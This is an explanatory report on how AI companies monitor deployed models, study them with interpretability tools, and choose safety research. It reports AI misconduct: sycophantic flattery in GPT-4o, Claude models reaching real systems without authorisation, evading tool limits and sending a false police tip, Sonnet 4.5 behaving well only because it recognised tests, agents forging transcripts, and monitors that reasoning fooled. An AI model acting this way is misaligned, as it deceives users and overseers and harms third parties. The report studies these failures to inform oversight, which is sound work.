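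The August card was on time and included an unfavourable result. OpenAI had tested the new Sol in simulated long conversations about self-harm that were designed to be difficult. Sol followed OpenAI's policy in 90.1% of its replies, compared with 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced in ChatGPT, so the rate of violations had tripled. The original GPT-5.5 Instant had done worse than either, at 83.9%, so its launch card would have been a poor guide to the June version.

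OpenAI had not seen a similar increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users. It released the model without resolving this disagreement, which it planned to investigate through monitoring after launch.

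## What happens to monitoring after a model is launched?

Monitoring after launch can catch a fault quickly when it shows up in a large share of conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI took about three days to recognise one in GPT-4o. Rare events are much harder to catch. In 2026, Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police.

### From a logged conversation to a banned account

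Companies monitor for misuse to find customers who break the rules, such as people seeking help with fraud or weapons. This protects the product and the public, but it reveals little about how the model behaves over months of use or how it affects the people who talk to it. Those questions take longer to answer. A company can ban a fraudster in minutes, but researchers have to follow the same lonely people for months to learn whether a chatbot makes them more dependent on it.

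Anthropic says it monitors for misuse with classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. They check requests and replies and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules, which allow help with chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making dangerous chemicals.

Offline monitoring reviews stored records later. When customers let Claude operate a computer, Anthropic summarizes their activity in layers so reviewers can spot worrying patterns without reading every session. The company also relies on reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

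According to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, some violations trigger automatic action, while edge cases go into a queue for human review. Staff also audit the classifiers. Anthropic's Safeguards team does this work and, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. If the team confirms a violation, it can warn the user or suspend or ban the account. If the problem is in the model, the company can tighten a filter, change the model's standing instructions, restore an earlier version or withdraw the model.

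Reviewers can only go back to records the company has kept. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had completed an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, more than 16 times the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the first half of 2025. Releases sped up over the same period, but there is no sign that this reduced this kind of enforcement. The figures don't show whether Anthropic got better at detecting abuse or had more abusive sign-ups. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose from about 3% to about 11%, so the company may be banning more people by mistake.

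Reviewing only a sample of transcripts saves work and is a good way to find common problems. If a company reviews a random share s of its transcripts, and k of them contain a problem, the chance that it sees at least one of those is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

A company that sampled 5% of its transcripts would have a 99.4% chance of noticing a problem that occurred in 100 of them, but only a 5% chance of noticing one that occurred once.

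### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Within a year of launching GPT-4o, OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each update combined many small training changes that staff had tested separately. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, receives scores for them from several reward signals, and learns to write more replies like the high-scoring ones.

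The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the total reward is

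R = (1 − w)m + wu,

where m is the score from the main signal, u is the score from user ratings and w is the weight on user ratings. A candid reply scores m = 0.8 and u = 0.4, while a flattering one scores m = 0.6 and u = 0.9. When w is 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. When w is 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before launch.

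| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert spot checks | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers said its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
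| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Not part of the launch process |

The expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though automated tests and A/B results looked good. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the experts based on those results.

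OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults. The episode lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people could have encountered the faulty version.

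OpenAI then said that problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could now block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and promised to give expert spot checks more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to barely notice the difference.

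OpenAI doesn't blame a deadline in either post. It says it gave the wrong evidence too much weight and had no test for this particular fault. But the longer post adds that OpenAI was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance, and had not yet made this research part of the launch process. We would expect this if launches crowded out slower work, but also if OpenAI had considered the research less urgent. The post doesn't explain why the research had not been used.

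The first post says that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer A/B test might have shown whether users grew tired of the flattery or came to depend on it. But it would have helped only if OpenAI had measured something other than whether people liked the replies.

### A false police tip and other late discoveries

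In July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts for cases where its models had acted on real computer systems during tests. On July 30, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

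Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, it noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. They revealed a fourth such incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident happened before the model's release on February 5 and went unnoticed for about seven months, by which time Anthropic had replaced its flagship three times.

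Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, disclosed less severe cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic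 cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the company did not give the number of incidents or transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate how often such incidents occur.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia Police Department form on July 18 to claim that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model had been inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators.

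Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

None of these accounts links the delay to Anthropic's release schedule. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, which may have occupied some of the people who might have found the tip earlier. But the company was also investigating the more serious incidents, which would have kept many of the same people busy.

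Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) says that the company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample can easily miss a single form submission. According to Rijo, the review that began in July looked at cybersecurity tests first and only later widened to other runs with internet access. A model filling in forms on random websites would not have been an obvious priority.

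Anthropic might have found the tip sooner with more staff or a slower release schedule. Its remedy was instead a different kind of monitoring, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access and blocks the action before it happens. In October, Anthropic also cut off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools worked reliably.

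### Reports on models that companies had already replaced

The table below covers six company publications, or sets of publications, about the behaviour of particular released models. It counts a model as superseded if its maker had already released a newer flagship. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that models deployed in summer 2025 would take harmful actions on their own, and judged it very low but not negligible. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examined tests in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

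| Publication | Date | Released models | Superseded by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on sycophancy, two posts | Apr–May 2025 | GPT-4o | Yes |
| Bowman and colleagues | Oct 28, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | No |
| Anthropic on three test incidents | Jul 30, 2026 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 only |
| Anthropic on four test incidents | Sep 9, 2026 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 | All three |
| Anthropic on unintended actions | Oct 9, 2026 | Haiku 4.5, in the police case | Never a flagship |
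| Anthropic on the UK AISI tests | Oct 23, 2026 | Mythos 5 | Yes |

Three of the six dealt only with superseded models, and a fourth dealt with one superseded and one current model. These are a selection of well-documented cases, so the proportion may differ across everything companies publish. Enforcement figures, threat reports and usage studies are hard to count this way because they generally cover a company's products rather than one model.

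The September report shows why a company might keep studying a model it has replaced. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe the real systems were part of a simulation. Six weeks later, the company concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

To test this, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said its first analysis had been limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so the deadline that weakened the study was unrelated to a launch.

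Mythos 5 had stopped being the latest model eight days before this report came out, but the work was still useful for its successors. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic also added tests for this behaviour to its pre-release checks, which had not predicted the incidents.

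Anthropic had investigated the January incident in less depth than the others, partly because it had found the incident later and partly because it involved an early version of an older model whose training had been significantly different. This is the clearest sign among the cases here that a company may study a model less closely because it is older. METR planned to examine the incident along with the others, under an eight-week agreement with an option to extend.

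Five of the six entries in the table concern something that had gone wrong, and Bowman and colleagues' report was practice for a possible future requirement under Anthropic's safety framework. None of the six followed ordinary users for months to see how a model affected them.

### Did launches crowd out monitoring?

Companies may not publish the monitoring they do, or may publish it only much later. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, for about a month. Its staff had been creating the environments faster than its systems could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Anthropic described this on August 31, about four months later.

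Also in the spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It paused most new product features but still released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 between mid-April and early June. A company can therefore move many more people to protective work without stopping its launches, at least for a few months. The backlog of environments waiting to be checked is the best evidence that the pace of development can overwhelm safety staff, but Anthropic attributed it to the number of new environments and did not say release dates caused it.

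Anthropic didn't learn about the January incident until August or about the police tip until late September, so finished but unpublished work can't explain the late discoveries.

The published record is also small because one monitoring system can serve several models. Developers don't have to rebuild a classifier from scratch for each new model if it was trained on written rules. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers it built for Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, although each involved a different model. Outsiders can also test such systems separately from launches. METR spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both teams found new vulnerabilities.

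OpenAI uses records of its older models both to forecast how their successors will behave and to test the successors' factual accuracy. It built one such test from replies that users had flagged as wrong. On that test, OpenAI found that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant.

A shared monitoring system still needs to be checked against each new model. Anthropic tested offline monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Rerunning old cases with a new model is quick enough to do before a launch, so frequent releases make this work more repetitive but not impossible.

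Frequent changes do more damage to studies of how a model affects people over time. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026, and replaced it in ChatGPT in August. Each update probably helped users, since the model's replies about self-harm improved both times. But researchers who followed the same people from May through August would have studied at least three versions, and if those people's wellbeing changed, it would have been hard to tell which version was responsible.

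## Is interpretability work wasted when a model is replaced?

A model may be out of date before researchers finish studying its internals. Much of what they build works on only that model, so they have to rebuild it for the next one. Their methods and their ideas about what to look for stay useful longer.

### What a study produces

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. Each neuron produces one of these numbers, and a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

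To get around this, researchers often train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, that learns a dictionary of features. It rewrites a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is constant, each d is the direction that stands for one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Almost all the f values are zero for any given piece of text, and ideally each of the others stands for something a person can name. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

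Researchers can also trace a mechanism, the chain of features that leads to an answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. A probe is a simpler tool that multiplies the activations x by a list of weights w and adds up the results to give a score, w·x.

A probe depends on where a particular model stores a concept, so it may not work on that model's successor. Suppose a model represents "this is a test" as (1, 0) and its successor represents it as (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) scores 1 on the old model and 0 on the new one, although both models represent the concept. Researchers could rotate the probe to match if the successor's activations were just a rotated copy of the old ones, but successors can also differ in size and in which concepts they have learned.

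Some newer tools are even more closely tied to one model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A closer reconstruction means the description must contain more information about the activations. Each new model needs its own pair of trained copies.

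| Product | What researchers redo for the next model | What they can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of features | Train it on the new activations | Training code, features to look for |
| Traced mechanism | Trace it again, or test whether it still holds | The hypothesis and the test prompts |
| Probe | Fit new weights | The labelled examples |
| Steering vector, a direction added to or subtracted from activations to change behaviour | Recompute it | The prompts used to find it |
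| Natural language autoencoder | Train two copies of the new model | The training method |

The time it takes to refit a tool to a new model matters more for the next release than the time it took to invent the tool. Suppose a tool took a year to develop but takes two weeks to refit. If a company replaces its flagship model every ten weeks, the tool can be used for 80% of each new model's life. A tool that takes twelve weeks to refit would never be ready before the model was replaced.

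### The models in six major studies

The table below covers six well-known studies, three of which have not been mentioned yet. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) built a feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) did the same for Gemma 2, a model anyone can download. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined why training GPT-4o to do one narrow thing wrong, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations.

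| Study | Model | Model released | Study published | Flagship at publication? | Model retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mar 2024 | May 2024 | Never a flagship | Jul 21, 2025 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Mar 14, 2023 | Jun 2024 | No, replaced Nov 2023 | Mar to Oct 2026, depending on version |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 | Jun 2024 | Aug 2024 | Never a flagship | Not applicable, open weights |
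| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Oct 2024 | Mar 2025 | Never a flagship | Feb 19, 2026 |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Jun 2025 | No, replaced Sep 2024 | Oct 2026 to Jan 2027, depending on version |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | May 7, 2026 | No, replaced Apr 16, 2026 | Not before Feb 5, 2027 |

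None of the six models was its maker's flagship when its study came out, but all were still available. The gap between a model's release and its study ranged from under two months for Gemma 2 to about 15 months for GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Haiku had about two thirds of its service life left when its study came out.

Three of the models had never been flagships, so a slower release schedule would not have changed that result. Smaller models take less compute to run and to build dictionaries for, which gives researchers a reason to choose them however often the flagship changes. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the delay was so long that OpenAI would have had to keep each model as its flagship for more than a year to change it.

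Publication dates also make the work look less timely than it was inside the company. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 before its launch, which came 13 weeks before the paper was published. The delay mattered mainly to outsiders, who couldn't use or check the method until the paper came out.

### What carries over to the next model

The best evidence that models share internal features comes from "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that separately trained model organisms converge on nearly the same direction in their activations. It also cites evidence that training on different narrow tasks changes overlapping parts of a model.

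However, Soligo and colleagues' model organisms all started as copies of one base model, so they already shared much of their internal structure. Successive versions of a flagship model may be just as closely related if the developer changes only the post-training. A newly pretrained model could store the same concept in a completely different place, and these results don't show whether a direction would carry over to such a model.

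*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracts the relevant directions from the model before anyone has trained the fault into it. If this works for other behaviours, researchers could save time before a launch by starting to build their tools as soon as pretraining ends, instead of waiting for the finished model.

Methods have carried over to new models more reliably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same procedure on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and on all three the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations, also has to be fitted to each model. Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a separate readout to each group and mostly discards the groups that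 give poor results. This version can directly replace the old lens, so researchers will be able to use it on later models too.

Researchers can see what changed between two models by training a single dictionary of features on both at once, using a method called a "crosscoder" that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Each feature gets one direction in the old model and one in the new. If the direction's length is close to zero in one model, the feature probably exists only in the other. Researchers can use this to decide which old findings to recheck first, but they have to train a new crosscoder for each pair of models.

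Finding the same feature in two models isn't always evidence that the feature is real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that several popular methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A method that can find structure in a random network could also find it in every new flagship model. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. This takes extra time, but a result that passes is a better guide to the next model.

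### Interpretability before a launch

The best-known case of interpretability changing a pre-launch result is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

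Anthropic's interpretability team looked for the direction in the activations that represented being tested. It took one pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between the model's activations on the two as a steering vector, v. It then subtracted this vector while the model worked, so that the activations x became

x − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in about 8% of cases.

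That 8% is only a rough estimate of how the model would behave in real use. The steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. As Nanda and colleagues point out, it is also hard to show that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness rather than a side effect of the intervention. But the audit showed that the original score of 0% was not evidence of good behaviour.

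For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Test awareness also stopped Apollo Research from giving an assessment of the model, though Apollo could see it only when the model put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. Anthropic also used its feature dictionaries, comparing contrasting prompts to narrow down which features to examine.

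Going through the features is slow. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or word choice. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over each message before training the feature dictionary. An AI judge preferred the resulting features 77% of the time for how completely they described a message. They were less useful for picking out a particular message from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for standard features. If the method works on larger models, auditors would have much less to read before a launch.

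The length of the audits has to be inferred from the release schedule. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so the work on the new model itself probably took weeks, not months. A steering vector that needs only two prompts could plausibly be made in that time. Google DeepMind's team also aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks at a time before looking for a concrete task to test its findings on. But the audits relied on years of earlier research into how models represent concepts, and a team that only did audits would eventually run out of new methods.

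### Why two teams changed direction

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction. Tools that translate activations into text are already the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

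Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, on December 1, 2025. According to Nanda and colleagues, it stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and turned to practical problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) go well. The team now judges its methods by whether they succeed at tasks with measurable results, such as stopping a model from acting differently when it is tested.

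Frequent releases don't seem to explain these changes well. If releases were the cause, we would expect the teams to prefer projects that finish before the next flagship. But with ten weeks between flagships, Anthropic would release at least two more in 6 months and seven in 18. The timing at Google doesn't fit well either, because its team changed direction over a year that included 34 weeks without a new flagship, though Google did release smaller models.

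The difficulty of the original goal is a better explanation. Nanda and colleagues say they were disappointed with their own and others' progress. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected classifiers built from dictionary features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The dictionaries' reconstructions also left a significant error that showed no sign of going away. A slower release schedule would not have solved these problems, because researchers can run into them even on a downloadable model whose weights never change. Lindsey likewise writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

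Expectations about AI progress also influenced Nanda and colleagues' choice. They think artificial general intelligence could arrive within two to five years, and they especially value work that would pay off by then. But they say they would want quick feedback even if artificial general intelligence were 20 years away, so this belief can't fully explain their choice.

Lindsey, at Anthropic, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning becomes less informative, safety staff need other ways to see what a model is doing. Lindsey's team had spent a lot of time investigating the recent incidents in which Claude attacked real systems.

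The release schedule may still have influenced which practical problems the teams chose. Nanda and colleagues' motivating example is the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which took place because a launch was coming. Such audits produce clear results that people use right away, so they look better than open-ended research when a team decides what to do next. Teams may also be reluctant to blame their employer's launches in public. But both teams had good reason to change course even without pressure from the release schedule.

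Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, disputes that the original goal is out of reach, arguing that neurons only looked tangled because of flaws in older networks and weak tools. After ordinary changes to the design of one image network, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. If this also holds for frontier language models, researchers could study neurons directly instead of training a new dictionary for every release. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this work during the company's talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

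### What happens to the weights?

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model and examine its internals. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models used significantly within the company from then on.

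Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with keeping the model available to the public. Anthropic says the cost of public access grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the company's promise to preserve weights as going beyond anything other AI companies had done, but he wanted practical ways for people to keep using the models.

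A company can still study its own model after retiring it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their results on Claude Haiku 3.5 eleven weeks after Anthropic retired it, though they may have run the experiments earlier. Outsiders can apply to use the retired Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's API, but the company hasn't promised the same access to other models.

An ordinary API returns text, not activations, so most outside researchers couldn't study the internals of a closed model even when it was new. Once the model is retired, they can no longer compare its behaviour with that of later models. They can also lose the ability to modify a model. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and from January 6, 2027 even existing customers won't be able to train new variants. Outside researchers first found emergent misalignment, the subject of two of the studies discussed here,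 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o.

An unavailable model can also limit an investigation. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the six days METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI studying the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out having missed better forgeries. With the model, the investigators could have rerun key moments, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or looked for signs of intent in its activations. Henry cautions that current interpretability tools struggle with long, complex episodes like this one.

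Keeping every model also carries a risk. *On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should break its promise to preserve a model's weights if the model is so dangerous that its developer has to shut it down quickly, because an outsider might steal the stored weights or another AI system might copy them out. The models that are most dangerous to keep could also be the most useful to study after an incident.

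Researchers can study open-weight models the longest. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) still studied GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Anthropic's fellows tested their message-averaged dictionaries on Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model from 2024. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for several open models so that others could continue the work.

However, older and smaller models may not show the behaviour that safety researchers most want to understand. Nobody could have found Sonnet 4.5's response to tests by studying GPT-2. Researchers can partly get around this by training a behaviour into an open model, for example by fine-tuning it on artificial documents. Nanda and colleagues cite work that used this method to study evaluation awareness. Because researchers know what behaviour they added, they can more easily check whether a tool finds it,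 but they still have to test the tool on a frontier model that developed the behaviour by itself.

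## What decides which safety research companies do?

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed direction mainly because their original goal proved very hard. But a company's choice of safety research also depends on what its managers reward, how hard its rivals are competing and who gets the computing power. Any of these could lead a company to neglect slow research, even if it rarely released products.

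### When managers can measure only part of the job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

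Suppose a safety researcher works 40 hours a week and is happy to divide them however the company likes. The researcher spends m hours on launch tests, which a manager can count, and u hours on slow research, which nobody can judge for years. The company needs some of each, and the value it gets is

V = √(m × u).

When the researcher is on a fixed salary and told to split the week evenly, the company gets √(20 × 20) = 20. When the company adds a bonus for each hour of launch tests, the researcher works 50 hours but spends them all on tests, so the company gets √(50 × 0) = 0.

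Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that if the unmeasured task is essential, and each hour spent on it is an hour not spent on the measured one, a fixed wage is better than any bonus that rises steadily with measured performance. In their model, workers on a fixed wage still do some work because they enjoy it up to a point, which seems true of many safety researchers.

A bonus does less harm when the two tasks compete less closely. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the best reward for an hour of measured work is

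a = v₁ − kv₂

where v₁ is the value to the company of one more measured hour, v₂ is the value of one more unmeasured hour, and k is how many unmeasured hours the worker drops for each extra measured one. Suppose v₁ is 10 and v₂ is 15. If k is 0.4, the best reward is 4. If k is 0.8, it is −2, so the company shouldn't reward launch tests at all. If launch tests make slow research easier, k is negative. With k at −0.2 the best reward is 13, more than the launch tests are worth on their own. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example, since a launch gave Anthropic's interpretability researchers a problem on which to try their methods.

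A safety team of ten people has 520 person-weeks a year. If each launch needs 60 person-weeks, two launches a year leave 400 for other work and six leave 160. Hiring could make up that loss. But if promotions depend on smooth launches, the team may spend the 400 person-weeks refining its launch tests, in which case a slower schedule would free up time without producing more long-term research.

Holmstrom and Milgrom propose splitting the jobs. One worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards for results, and another does the rest, with pay that depends less on results. AI companies already do something like this when they keep an interpretability team separate from the staff who run launch tests.

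The evidence for the theory comes from businesses such as fast-food chains, where franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus. This evidence doesn't show that AI companies reward launches more than research. Safety researchers also have an audience outside the company, so a published paper can earn them recognition that their managers don't give.

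### A race in which safety costs time

Even a company that values slow research might skip it for fear of falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

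A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team settles on

s = μ / (en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en.

With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Cutting precautions slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but it adds danger only if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals. Halving the enmity (e) removes the risk entirely with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five.

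The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other. If the two teams in the first example learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. This is a concern for AI companies, which learn a lot about their rivals from public tests and rankings.

The model assumes a single race with one winner, but a company that launches every ten weeks can lose one round and win the next. It also assumes that safety work always delays a release. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards before the company could release GPT-6 Astra, so skipping that work would not have brought the launch forward. Companies have much less to lose by skipping a study that no launch depends on.

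The evidence on testing is mixed. People involved in OpenAI's testing in 2025 blamed competition for the rush, as the model would predict. But METR's testing windows got longer over the following year, with no sign that competition had eased.

### Eighty papers from three companies

Published research gives some idea of what companies chose to study. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, where they counted papers whose first author worked at one of the three companies. They sorted each paper into the best fit among 11 categories, based on its title and abstract.

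Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company stands to gain from each kind of research. They considered three incentives:

- **Reputation:** a good safety record attracts customers and staff, and an accident drives them away.
- **Regulation:** research can help a company comply with rules, but it can also give governments reasons to write new ones.
- **Usefulness:** some safety techniques make the product better.

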